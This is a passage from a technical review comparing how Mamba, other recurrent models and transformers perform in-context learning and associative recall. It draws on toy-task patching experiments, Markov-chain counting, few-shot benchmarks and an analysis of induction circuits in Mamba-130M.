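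Li and colleagues also tested the idea on film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, using prompts with eight labelled examples, some corrupted by inserting the phrase "James Bond". With three quarters of the examples corrupted, a three-layer Mamba reached 74.1% accuracy when the corrupted ones were farthest from the query and 72.0% when they were closest. Linear attention stayed near 70% in both cases. Mamba's drop is as expected from exponential decay, because putting the corrupted examples closest to the query leaves the clean ones farther away. Although the reviews are natural language, the models are small and were trained only on this task, so the experiment is still closer to the toy regressions than to a language model that learns to do in-context learning from ordinary text.

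## Small models trained on recall and pattern copying

In the regression experiments, a good answer draws on every example in the prompt. Text prediction more often requires finding one earlier item and repeating what followed it, as in induction. In the paper that introduced Mamba, Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on a synthetic version of this task, using sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 16. Test lengths ranged from 64 to 1,048,576 tokens. Mamba had perfect accuracy at every length. No other model generalized beyond twice the training length, although Gu and Dao could not test attention models past 16,384 tokens because of memory limits.

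One explanation for Mamba's success on the task is that its token-dependent update lets a stored item survive any number of irrelevant tokens. But the task needs little storage, since recording which token last followed each token takes only 16 entries. Accuracy alone also can't show which part of the model connects a token to its successor.

### Where the key goes

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, looked for that part with a harder task, associative recall. The prompt lists pairs of keys and values and ends with one of the keys:

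> K 4 R 7 M 2 B 9 | R

The right answer is 7. Their prompts had 32 key-value pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, with separate tokens for keys and values. Every pairing was equally likely, so a model couldn't learn the answers in advance. They trained two-layer models of seven architectures at several widths and measured the probability each model assigned to the right answer.

The experimenters then patched the models. They changed the first R to another key, which removed the basis for answering 7, and the probability of 7 fell sharply. Next they copied one activation from the original run into this corrupted run, at the input to the second layer. They did this separately at the key (the first R), the value (7) and the query (the last R).

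If the answer comes back after patching at the value, the first layer had already carried the key there, and the second layer used it. This is the transformer's induction circuit. If the answer comes back at the query, the first layer had finished the whole lookup, which is direct retrieval. If it comes back at the key, the second layer does the whole lookup. At each architecture's best width, the probabilities in percent were:

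| Architecture | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.9 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 98.9 | 8.2 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 85.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 85.3 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and Hyena uses long convolutions. The remaining two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, never exceeded 9%.

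Mamba and attention both do well on this task, but they route the key information differently. All the successful Mamba models completed the lookup in the first layer, except one of width 32, which did it in the second. Results from single-layer models confirmed the difference between the architectures. Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy with one layer, compared with 91.25% with two, while attention failed with one layer.

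### What the short convolution carries

Restoring the answer at the query shows that the first layer retrieved it, but not how. Arora and colleagues therefore varied the short convolution, which normally spans four tokens in Mamba. Mamba didn't learn the task at all with a span of one token or no convolution, but it did with a span of two, the minimum needed to cover a key and its value together.

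Patching the convolution's output showed that in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the first layer's convolution carried the key to the *next key*. In the example, the layer would store the pair R–7 while reading M, when its four-token window covers 4, R, 7 and M. The remaining model carried the key to the value, in its second layer. This is the mechanism one would expect, in which the layer writes the pair while reading 7.

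Forming the pair at M can't be essential. A two-token window there covers only 7 and M and misses the key, so the models with the shorter filter presumably formed the pair at the value, 7. But patching only the value token in a normal Mamba would have missed the mechanism in nine cases out of ten.

Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, because it first associates the key with its value and later retrieves the pair. Mamba does go through both stages, but a single layer carries them out, and no earlier layer stores the key at the value's position. The mechanism therefore also fits the definition of direct retrieval given above, and the disagreement is about what to call it.

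Keys and values are seldom adjacent in text, so Arora and colleagues built a second task, associative treecall, from a random grammar that generates tree-structured strings. The model sees a symbol and has to name that symbol's parent in the tree, whose distance in tokens varies. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width, again by direct retrieval.

Mamba could also solve this task without the convolution. At width 256, a Mamba with no convolution gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%, and patching now restored the answer mainly at the value. The model had learned two-layer induction. Only its recurrent state could have moved the key to the value, so Mamba's state can do what a previous-token head does.

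The tree task is a less strict test of recall, because its vocabulary has only 20 symbols and the grammar makes some pairings more likely than others. When Arora and colleagues kept a fifth of the possible pairings out of training, all architectures were much less accurate on those pairings. Attention scored 68.1% on them, compared with 95.6% on familiar pairings. The same positions carried the information in both cases, so the models use the mechanism on new pairings but also rely on what they memorized about the grammar.

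### Counting what came next

In associative recall each key has one value, whereas a word in a text can have many continuations that a good predictor has to weigh. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Markov to Laplace* using Markov chains of order $k$, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last $k$ symbols. Each prompt comes from a new chain, so the model has to estimate the probabilities from the prompt.

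For a chain of zeros and ones, the best possible prediction is

$$P(\text{next symbol is } j) = \frac{n_j+\beta}{n+2\beta}.$$

$n$ is the number of times the current context occurred earlier in the prompt, and $n_j$ is the number of times $j$ followed it. The constant $\beta$ keeps unseen continuations from getting probability zero. With $\beta = 1$, if 1 followed the current context three times out of four, the formula gives 1 a probability of 4/6.

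A one-layer Mamba-2 learned to match this formula almost exactly, while a two-layer transformer matched it less closely and a one-layer transformer failed. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that a simplified Mamba layer can compute the formula exactly for first-order chains by using its state as a table of transition counts. At each token, the layer adds one to the count for the latest transition, then reads out the row for the current symbol.

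They also compared the trained models' parameters with this construction. The decay had settled at about 1, so old counts didn't fade. The match between $B$ and $C$ was close to zero for transitions from any symbol other than the current one, as the lookup requires. This is better evidence of a shared algorithm than similar predictions would be, at least for the simplified layer.

The short convolution again has to span at least $k+1$ tokens for a chain of order $k$. Without a convolution, and with a decay of 1, a layer's state is a sum of one contribution per token, so it doesn't depend on token order. The sequences 0 1 0 1 0 and 0 0 1 1 0 would therefore produce the same state. But 0 is followed by 1 both times in the first sequence and only once in the second, so with $\beta = 1$ the correct probabilities that the next token is 1 are 3/4 and 1/2. In the experiments, a single layer without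 convolution failed even at a width of 1,000, while two such layers succeeded.

Mamba can also discard its counts. Bondaschi and colleagues added a special token after which the chain's probabilities changed. The trained model set its decay to 0 at that token, which erased the counts, and to 1 everywhere else, which kept them.

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten architectures on a harder version of the problem. Each prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from a new random automaton, a machine with 4 to 12 states that emits a symbol whenever it changes state. The model has to continue with symbols the automaton allows. The last few symbols don't always reveal the automaton's state. No architecture did well with a single layer.

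Transformers did best by a clear margin. They had formed n-gram heads, which extend induction to longer matches. Such a head finds earlier places where the last two tokens occurred in the same order and attends to the token that came next. Most of the other models did worse than a simple program that counts such matches, unless they had a great deal of training data.

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations to see what the recurrent models computed instead. All the models encoded how often single symbols occurred. The probes had much larger errors on Mamba and the other recurrent models than on transformers when estimating how often each symbol followed one or two given symbols. Mamba does keep some of this information, since probes on Mamba were more reliable than probes on most other non-transformers at detecting whether a given combination had occurred. The probes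 don't show whether Mamba uses this information, and nobody tested that by patching the models' activations.

Both groups ran tests on natural text. Akyürek and colleagues built fixed n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters and trained the models on 7 billion tokens. The heads lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better) by 4.2% in RetNet and 2.6% in GLA, two recurrent models based on linear attention. This suggests that the models hadn't learned to match patterns well enough by themselves. But perplexity fell most, by 6.7%, in the transformer, the only architecture that forms such heads unaided in the toy task, so the gain doesn't measure what recurrent models lack. Akyürek and colleagues didn't test Mamba in this experiment.

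Bondaschi and colleagues instead removed the convolution. This raised perplexity by 11%, from 27.55 to 30.68, in a Mamba-2 with 14.5 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles, but only from 21.38 to 21.46 in a 12-layer model with 110 million parameters. They suggest that other layers take over the convolution's role in deeper models, which fits the two-layer solutions found in the toy models. However, most tokens in an article don't depend on exact recall, so a model could lose some of that ability with little change in average perplexity.

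### Limits from the state and limits from training

A recurrent model may fail at recall because its state is too small, or because training didn't find a solution that the state has room for. The first limit is certain to apply at some point. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that any recurrent model whose predictions stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best ones on binary chains of order $k$ needs at least

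$$2^k\,(1-3\varepsilon)\,\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of state, however many layers it has. With an error of 0.05, that is about 3,800 bits for order 10 and 3.9 million for order 20. The model doesn't know which context it will meet next, so it has to keep counts for all of them. Text is more forgiving, because most sequences of 20 tokens never occur.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, argue that many reported recall failures come from how the models were trained. In more than 3,000 training runs, they found that Mamba solves recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, with near-zero accuracy outside it. Attention tolerates a wide range, so a coarse learning-rate search makes Mamba look incapable when it was only badly trained. With a finer search, Mamba solved long-sequence versions of the task on which earlier work had reported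 failure.

State size still mattered in their experiments. They compared two 150-million-parameter Mamba models on a task that requires copying a whole string. The model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 reached 16% accuracy, while the one with 12 layers and a width of 1,408 reached 100%. A wider layer has a larger state, and adding layers evidently doesn't make up for a state that is too small.

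Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a well-tuned one-layer Mamba kept 98% accuracy on recall after they removed its convolution. By contrast, Arora and colleagues found no recall without the convolution, even though they also searched for the best learning rate, over a thousandfold range. If Okpekpe and Orvieto's result holds, something else must tie a key to its value. The decay is a candidate, because each token scales everything already in the state by a factor that depends on that token, so the state retains some information about token order. Okpekpe and Orvieto didn't patch the model, so this explanation is a guess.

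Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, took up the conflict. They trained very small one-layer models, all with a state of 1,024 numbers, to recall 32 pairs, and switched the convolution on and off. With the same learning rate for all, average accuracy was:

| Recurrence | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% |
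| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| RWKV-7 | 65.3% | 99.2% |
| RWKV-7 without its delta-rule term | 39.0% | 95.8% |

Tuning the learning rate raised Gated DeltaNet without convolution to 87.0%, so much of the convolution's benefit in that architecture came from making training easier. Mamba-2 without convolution never exceeded 17.2%. The experiment supports Okpekpe and Orvieto on learning rates and Arora and colleagues on Mamba's need for the convolution. It doesn't explain the 98% that Okpekpe and Orvieto obtained with the original Mamba. That model's separate decay rates may leave more room for other solutions.

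In the table, the delta-rule term in RWKV-7 adds 26 percentage points without the convolution but only about 3 with it. At this scale, being able to replace an old value matters less than having access to the key and value together.

Boesch and Wee then separated the two kinds of failure. When they increased the number of pairs from 8 to 32, accuracy in the weaker models declined gradually, as expected if the state was filling up. In another task, two-layer models had to remember only 4 pairs while reading irrelevant tokens. All the recurrent models stayed at chance, even in sequences of 64 tokens, while attention achieved perfect accuracy. Limited capacity can't explain the recurrent models' failure, since some of these architectures could store 32 pairs.

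The cause was training. Boesch and Wee kept the architecture unchanged but varied the distance between the pairs and the query, so that training also included easy cases. A bidirectional Gated DeltaNet then went from 2% to 100% in its best runs, and 7 of 10 runs succeeded. A version that reads only forwards, as language models do, succeeded in 5 of 10 runs with a similar method. Boesch and Wee didn't repeat this with Mamba-2, so its failure may have another cause.

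They also report trying this training on language models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which they had converted from attention to recurrent layers. The models learned to retrieve only tokens that had appeared in the retrieval training and stayed at chance on the rest. A lookup learned on one set of symbols therefore may not work on others, which is a reason for caution about applying toy results to language.

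### Small hybrids

*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) compares transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and hybrids of about 150 to 160 million parameters, all trained only on synthetic retrieval. In the first task, the model receives two tokens from somewhere in a sequence and must produce the three that followed them.

The hybrids learned this from about a tenth as much data as the pure SSMs needed, and most needed less than the transformer. One attention layer after every four Mamba layers was enough for a large improvement over Mamba alone. A larger state helped the SSMs, but they remained behind the transformer. Hybrids trained on sequences of at most 100 tokens were still nearly perfect on sequences several times as long, and got worse only at about 1,000 tokens. That test included only the hybrids with the most attention layers.

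Mamba-2 did better when the two query tokens came first. It could then detect them as it processed the sequence and ignore the rest, instead of storing the whole sequence in case any part was needed. Pantazopoulos and colleagues also inserted the query tokens at several places, each time with a different continuation. With the query first, Mamba-2 output the continuation from the last segment in more than 80% of cases. Transformers and hybrids with alternating layers output continuations from each segment about equally often. Hybrids with parallel branches favored the last segment, but less strongly than Mamba-2.

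The second task asks for a token's position in a sequence of 200. The transformer learned it with about 7 million examples and the hybrids with about 12 million, while the pure SSMs hadn't learned it after 20 million, whatever their state size. Models with Mamba layers learned the positions at the start and end of the sequence first, then worked inwards. Unlike transformers, they also gave neighbouring positions similar internal vectors. Pantazopoulos and colleagues think this may slow learning, because the model has to tell neighbouring positions apart. Adding Mamba layers to attention can therefore help with one kind of retrieval and hinder another.

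These comparisons measure what the hybrids can do but do not show which type of layer performs the retrieval. A few attention layers have a large effect, so the retrieval probably happens there, but ablation would be needed to confirm this.

### What to expect in a pretrained model

If a pretrained Mamba recalls adjacent key-value pairs the way the toy models do, most of the lookup should happen in one layer, where the short convolution combines the key with the value. Patching the convolution's output should then change the answer, and experiments should test the patch at both the value token and the token after it. When the key and value are too far apart for the convolution to span, the tree task suggests that an earlier layer may move information about the key to the value's position. The same model could use both mechanisms.

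Disabling the convolution in such a layer after training should damage recall, even though a deep model trained without the convolution has almost the same perplexity as one trained with it. The model trained without it can learn another way to perform recall during training.

Going by the Markov chain experiments, if a prompt of random tokens contains A followed by B three times and by C once, a model that counts should favour B after the next A, roughly in proportion to the counts. If the model's decay is below 1, recent cases should weigh more, so moving the A-C pair closer to the end should raise the probability of C. With a four-token convolution, a single layer can match at most three preceding tokens, and longer matches should need several layers.

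If limited capacity is the problem, accuracy should fall gradually as the number of pairs grows. If a model instead fails with four pairs and some irrelevant text, the cause is more likely to be its training data than the capacity of its state. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases at many distances, much like the varied training data that helped Gated DeltaNet, so pretrained models may be less prone to this failure than toy models.

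If hybrid models work like the toy models, removing their attention layers should hurt exact retrieval far more than removing a similar number of recurrent layers, because attention can do the lookup without the recurrent layers also learning it.

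## How pretrained models improve with more context

Before looking inside a pretrained model, researchers can measure how much it improves with more context. They plot its accuracy on a task against the number of examples in the prompt, and its average loss against token position in a text.

Olsson and colleagues reduce the second curve to one score, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. They start at the 50th token because a text's language and type are usually clear by then, so the score leaves out the easy gains from identifying them. But the score can rank a better model lower. If one model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 and another's from 2.9 to 2.6, their scores are −0.4 and −0.3, so the first ranks higher even though the second is at least as good at both positions. This matters when comparing recurrent models with transformers, because the two differ early in a text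 as well as late.

### Accuracy with more examples

Grazzi and colleagues made an early comparison of the first kind, using Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, RWKV-4, and the transformers Pythia, GPT-J and LLaMA. The tasks were short, such as translating a word, naming a country's capital or giving the next letter of the alphabet. They report 27 tasks, but their results table lists 18. For each task, they averaged accuracy over 400 generated test sets with five examples each.

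The largest Mamba came close to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and matched GPT-J and Pythia. Its accuracy at translating English words into Spanish rose from 3% without examples to 75% with five. Mamba also beat RWKV-4 at every comparable size, and the lead remained as the number of examples grew. This comparison is fairly well controlled because both models were trained on the same dataset, the Pile.

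Even the smallest Mamba changed words to lower case perfectly after five examples, though it never did so without them. But it named a country's capital correctly less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the largest Mamba. Five examples are evidently enough to show a small model what kind of answer to give, but they don't contain the capitals of other countries. Much of the improvement on such tasks therefore comes from recognizing the task.

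### Wrong labels and flipped labels

Changing the labels in the examples is one way to separate recognizing a task from learning it. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2026) did this in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* with seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Mamba, Mamba-2, three transformers and two hybrids, Hymba (parallel) and Zamba2 (sequential). They used 17 datasets that mostly test knowledge already in the weights, such as capitals and translations, and 16 that require understanding a given text, such as detecting hate speech. Each prompt contained up to 32 examples, and all, some or none of the labels were correct.

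The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. On the knowledge datasets, Mamba scored 13.9 without examples, 58.8 with four correct examples and 62.8 with 32. The first four examples brought more than 90% of the gain, and the other models show much the same pattern. Mamba still scored 49.4 when only a quarter of the 32 examples were correct. When all 32 were wrong, it scored 19.3, slightly better than with no examples, perhaps because wrong capitals still show that the answer should be a city.

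The results were different on the text-understanding datasets. For the last two columns of this table, Wang, Tse and Zhu flipped the labels by consistently replacing each one with another. In a hate-speech task, for instance, every hateful message might be labeled "non-hate", both in the examples and in the scoring.

| Model | No examples | 32 correct | 32 wrong | No examples, flipped scoring | 32 flipped |
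|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 29.0 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 27.7 | 38.8 | 23.9 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 28.7 | 37.4 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 44.8 |
| Hymba | 32.9 | 39.8 | 23.5 | 34.6 | 42.9 |
| Zamba2 | 34.5 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 34.4 | 41.6 |
| Mamba | 34.6 | 36.6 | 23.8 | 35.2 | 42.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 34.1 | 34.9 | 23.8 | 35.8 | 41.3 |

Correct examples raised Mamba-2's score by 0.8 points and Zamba2's by 1.7, while Qwen2.5 gained 15.5. Mamba's gain of 2.0 was similarly small, although Wang, Tse and Zhu single out only Mamba-2 and Zamba2 as gaining little. With flipped labels, the differences between architectures mostly disappear. Mamba-2 gained 5.5 points, Zamba2 7.2 and Mamba 7.4, compared with 7.1 to 9.2 for the transformers.

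A model that used the examples only to recognize the task, and then answered from its training, would not improve on flipped tasks, so the gains rule out task recognition as the whole explanation. They also show that Mamba-2 isn't simply ignoring the labels when correct ones fail to help it. In the wrong-label column, it loses ten points when all the labels are wrong, which wouldn't happen if it ignored them.

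However, the models may not have learned much about the texts. On a task with two equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer gets a macro-F1 of 33, and one that guesses at random gets 50. With three labels, they get 17 and 33. Scores around 35 are close to what a model can get without reading the text, and some of the improvement on flipped tasks could come from learning which label is most common in the examples. Shuffling the answers among the flipped examples would test this, because it leaves the label frequencies unchanged, but Wang, Tse and Zhu shuffled only the original labels. In that test, with 32 examples, Mamba-2 scored 3.5 points higher with correctly paired answers than with shuffled ones, and Mamba scored 4.5 points higher, so the models do use the pairing to some extent.

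Models with similar scores can also work differently internally. In the same study, adding function vectors to prompts without examples helped Mamba considerably but barely helped Mamba-2.

### The same training data at 8 billion parameters

Wang, Tse and Zhu had to use models trained on different data, which may explain some of the differences they found. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* by training a Mamba, a Mamba-2 and a transformer, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then trained a Mamba-2, a transformer and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feedforward layers.

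The pure SSMs matched or beat the transformers on many standard tests, but not on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, where guessing gives 25%:

| Model | Training tokens | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 38.3% | 46.3% |
| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 28.9% | 29.2% |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 45.7% | 50.1% |
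| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 47.3% | 48.7% |
| Hybrid | 3.5 trillion | 51.5% | 53.6% |

After the shorter training, five examples raised the transformer's accuracy by 8 points but didn't help the SSMs. After the longer training, Mamba-2 was nearly as accurate as the transformer but gained only 1.5 points from the examples, compared with the transformer's 4.4. The hybrid was the most accurate and gained 2.1 points. A high few-shot score can therefore come almost entirely from how well a model performs without examples.

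The weaker SSMs did have the knowledge the questions test. When Waleffe and colleagues left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities of the full answers, the three models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens all scored between 38% and 39.3% with five examples. The researchers suggest that SSMs have trouble routing their knowledge of each answer into a single letter. But Mamba-2 did almost as badly (30.7%, against 46.6% for the transformer) when the prompt listed the options and the model had to give the answer's text instead of its letter. The SSMs therefore seem to have trouble using a list of options from the prompt, whether they answer with a letter or with text.

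A longer training run largely solved this, but it also used a larger batch and three times the peak learning rate. Mamba is sensitive to the learning rate on toy recall tasks, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole improvement. Other recurrent models have learned the format too. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution (2025)* reports 55.0% on five-shot MMLU for a model with 2.9 billion parameters, close to the 56.5% of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The RWKV-6 model of similar size had reached 28.3%, but RWKV-7 started from an RWKV-6 checkpoint and had more than twice as much training in total, so its delta-rule layers can't explain the whole gain.

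Extra training didn't help with exact recall. Waleffe and colleagues gave the models a phone book of random names and numbers, two example questions with answers, and a question asking for one person's number. The transformer answered almost perfectly up to its training length of 4,096 tokens. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still did so after 3.5 trillion training tokens. More context makes a recurrent model worse at this test because each new entry has to share the state with all the others.

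The wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". Such errors are expected when the model's state is full, whereas a model that had never learned to look up names would be wrong even with a short phone book. Giving the name before the phone book also improved accuracy, as seeing the query first did for the small Mamba-2 models, but accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens.

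### Loss along a text

Phone books are an extreme case, and loss at each token position shows how much the same limits matter in ordinary text. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter transformers and recurrent models on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the layer that mixes information between tokens. Most of the recurrent models predicted better than the transformer up to about the 64th token and worse after that.

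The recurrent models would thus get worse Olsson scores because their loss is lower at the 50th token and, in most cases, higher at the 500th. Only the higher loss at the 500th token is a weakness. Average loss has the opposite problem, because an advantage on early tokens can hide a disadvantage on later ones.

The gap grows farther into a text. According to *Forgetting Transformer (2025)*, the loss of Mamba-2, DeltaNet and another recurrent model, HGRN2, starts to flatten at around 5,000 tokens and stops falling after 10,000, whereas a transformer's continues to fall throughout its training length. Researchers usually interpret a falling curve as a sign that a model uses its whole context and a flat one as a sign of limited use, as *Test-Time Training Done Right (2025)* states explicitly.

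A low loss late in a long text is weaker evidence that a model benefits from more context than a loss that keeps falling. Von Oswald and colleagues trained models on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 32,000. A transformer whose attention reaches back only 1,024 tokens per layer did about as well as the best recurrent models, and better on some texts, so most of the information that helps predict the next token is apparently nearby.

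Lower loss doesn't always come with higher few-shot accuracy either, and the models rank differently on different tasks. On word-unscrambling tasks with 100 examples, MesaNet, the recurrent model that von Oswald and colleagues propose, scored 10.1%, the billion-parameter transformer 7.0% and Mamba-2 4.2%. But the transformer beat MesaNet on translation with 50 examples, and on questions that require recalling something from the prompt it scored 52.3% to MesaNet's 41.8%.

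### Why a falling curve doesn't identify the mechanism

Steady improvement with more examples does not by itself show that a model is using gradient descent. The trained layer that Jiang and colleagues analysed improves this way, as an optimizer would, but other learners improve just as steadily, and on a simple task the curves can be identical.

Suppose that a prompt assigns the label plus or minus to each of eight invented words, with the labels chosen by coin flips. Each example shows one of the words, drawn at random, with its label. The query is also one of the eight, and four learners try to label it:

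- A lookup returns the label last seen with the word.
- A Bayesian learner counts how often each label occurred with the word and applies the smoothed formula from the Markov chain experiments, with $\beta = 1$.
- A one-step gradient learner counts plus as 1 and minus as −1, and adds up the labels for each word, multiplied by a step size of 0.3.
- A delta-rule learner uses the same step size but moves its estimate for the word towards each new label.

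If the learners keep the eight words fully apart, each of them is right whenever the query word has already appeared, and otherwise has to guess. After $n$ examples, the accuracy of all four is

$$1 - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac78\right)^n,$$

which is 71% after 4 examples, 83% after 8 and 94% after 16. No amount of data on this curve could tell them apart.

Trained models show the same ambiguity. MesaNet's layer is built to compute, at every token, the exact least-squares fit to the keys and values so far, apart from decay and a small regularization term. DeltaNet uses the delta rule, and Mamba-2 uses a decayed sum. Despite these different learning rules, all three models start ahead of the transformer and differ mainly in how soon they lose that lead.

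A model can also have lower loss throughout the context and still be worse at retrieval. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context (2025)* describes a model that actually learns by gradient descent as it processes text, updating some of its weights on the text so far. This isn't strictly in-context learning, because the weights change, but it is a useful reference case. Its loss was lower than that of full attention at every position, in contexts of both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, yet full attention was far better at retrieving specific items from the context. Comparing only the loss curves would therefore miss the difference in mechanism.

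### Tests that could separate the learners

The four learners do differ when examples repeat or contradict each other. The next table shows how strongly each learner favours plus for a single word, with negative numbers meaning that it favours minus. For the Bayesian learner, the number is P(plus) − P(minus).

| Learner | Plus once | Plus 3 times | Plus 10 times | Plus, plus, minus | Minus, plus, plus |
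|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the last label | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bayesian counting | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One gradient step | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Delta rule | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Order affects the lookup of the last label and the delta rule, but not the other two. If reordering the examples doesn't change a model's answer, both are therefore unlikely. If the answer does change, the result is harder to interpret, because any learner whose state decays also favours recent examples. *Stuffed Mamba (2024)* found that some heads in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model hardly decay, still keeping more than 99% of the first token's weight after 8,000 tokens. A strong order effect in such a model would have to come from other heads or from something other than decay.

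Repetition distinguishes the lookup from the other three algorithms, because the lookup gains nothing from a second copy. It also distinguishes the single gradient step from the delta rule, as in the regression example. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly note that a DeltaNet layer generally needs several copies of a pair to store it accurately, while a MesaNet layer can store it from one. The test needs care in a language model because probabilities can't exceed 1, so they level off under any algorithm. Bayesian counting and the delta rule are also nearly indistinguishable for the first few repetitions, so an experiment to tell them apart would need either to use many copies or to change the order as well.

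A model's behaviour beyond its training length depends on the task as well as the architecture, so a decline there is not a reliable third way to distinguish gradient descent from lookup. A gradient step sized for 40 examples overshoots with 160, whereas a lookup should keep working until its state is full. But Grazzi and colleagues found that toy Mamba models trained on linear regression got worse beyond the trained number of examples, while those trained on small neural networks or decision trees kept improving.

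In language models, the decline often has causes unrelated to the learning algorithm. *RWKV-7 "Goose"* uses long books to compare models that share an architecture and a 4,000-token training length. The loss of models trained on the Pile kept falling far beyond that length. The loss of models trained on a larger multilingual dataset began to rise after about 10,000 tokens, and further training on long texts fixed this. The paper attributes the rise to overfitting to particular context lengths. However, the data may not be the only cause, because the multilingual models started from checkpoints of earlier RWKV versions, while the Pile models were trained from scratch.

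The state itself can also break down. *Stuffed Mamba* found that the mean and variance of Mamba-2's state explode once the text exceeds the training length. Something similar may happen in RWKV-7. In *Smooth Reading (2025)*, RWKV-7 perfectly retrieved a fact placed 2,048 or 5,120 tokens before the end of a text within its training length, but in a text of 256,000 tokens it couldn't retrieve the fact even from 2,048 tokens back. The fact was no farther away, so the total length must have caused the failure.

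Lahoti and colleagues found that a small architectural change can remove such a decline. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,048-token texts and tested whether the models could find a fact hidden in filler. In one version of the test, a hybrid of Mamba-3 and attention scored 100% at 2,048 tokens and 9.4% at 4,096. The same kind of hybrid with an extra normalization layer in its Mamba-3 layers scored 96.0% at 4,096. Normalization only rescales activations, so the first hybrid's failure is weak evidence about how it finds the fact at shorter lengths.

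A decline in accuracy is evidence about the algorithm only if the experiment separates the number of examples from the length of the text. An experimenter could keep the prompt at a fixed length within the training range and replace filler with more and more short examples. If accuracy then fell as examples were added, and repeating a single example made the model overshoot in the same way, a gradient step of fixed size would be a good explanation. If accuracy fell only when the prompt became longer, the cause would more likely be the model's state.

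## Induction and retrieval circuits in pretrained Mamba

If pretrained Mamba works like the toy recall models, a single layer will both join an adjacent key and value and later look the value up. Wang and colleagues aimed to compare Mamba with transformers, but they traced induction through the pretrained Mamba-130M in enough detail to check this. The model has 24 layers, numbered from 0.

The experiment used random sequences of the form A B … A, where the correct continuation is B, with the second A 8 to 128 tokens after the first. It measured the change in B's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, averaged over 128 sequences at each distance. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 9 points divides the odds of B by about 8,000.

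### Three patches in Mamba-130M

Wang and colleagues used their first patch to locate the layer. They ran the model on A B′ … A, where a different token follows the first A. They then took one layer's state from just before the second A and put it into the run on A B … A, without letting the change act through any other layer's state. Patching layer 17 lowered B's logit by 8.1 to 10.2 points, and distance made little difference. Patching layer 20 lowered it by 0.7 to 2.0 points, and most other layers had almost no effect.

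Layer 17's state combines information from all earlier tokens, so the second patch replaced the input to the state update at one token at a time. Replacing the input at A or B had no effect, but replacing it at the token after B lowered the logit by 9.1 to 16.8 points, so the pair enters the state at that token.

At the token after B, the convolution's four-token window also covers B, A and the token before A. The third patch changed the convolution's input. Replacing B with B′ at B's position lowered the logit by 9.1 to 15.2 points. Replacing A with another token, A′, at A's position lowered it by 8.3 to 11.4 points, even though B was still there. This is good evidence for a key-value lookup, because the patched layer still stores B but under the wrong key, so the second A no longer retrieves it.

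These drops aren't shares of one total, because at a distance of 32, patching one token's input caused a larger drop (16.8 points) than patching the whole state (8.7 points). Wang and colleagues didn't patch the query, so the evidence for how the second A reads the state is indirect.

### Comparison with the transformer and the toy models

| Step | Transformer | Mamba-130M | Toy Mamba on recall |
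|---|---|---|---|
| Joining A and B | An attention head in an earlier layer copies A to B's position | Layer 17's convolution joins them at the token after B | The first layer's convolution usually carries the key to the token after the value |
| Storing the pair | The vector at B's position holds both | Layer 17's state holds both | The first layer's state holds both |
| Looking up B at the second A | A head in a later layer attends to B's position | Layer 17 reads its own state | The first layer reads its own state |

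Mamba-130M matches the toy models more closely than it matches the transformer. In the test with A′, patching the convolution's input at B's position changed the logit by at most 1.5 points. Most of the information about A therefore reaches layer 17 at A's own position, and no earlier layer has copied it to B as a previous-token head would. This counts as direct retrieval under the definition used for the toy models.

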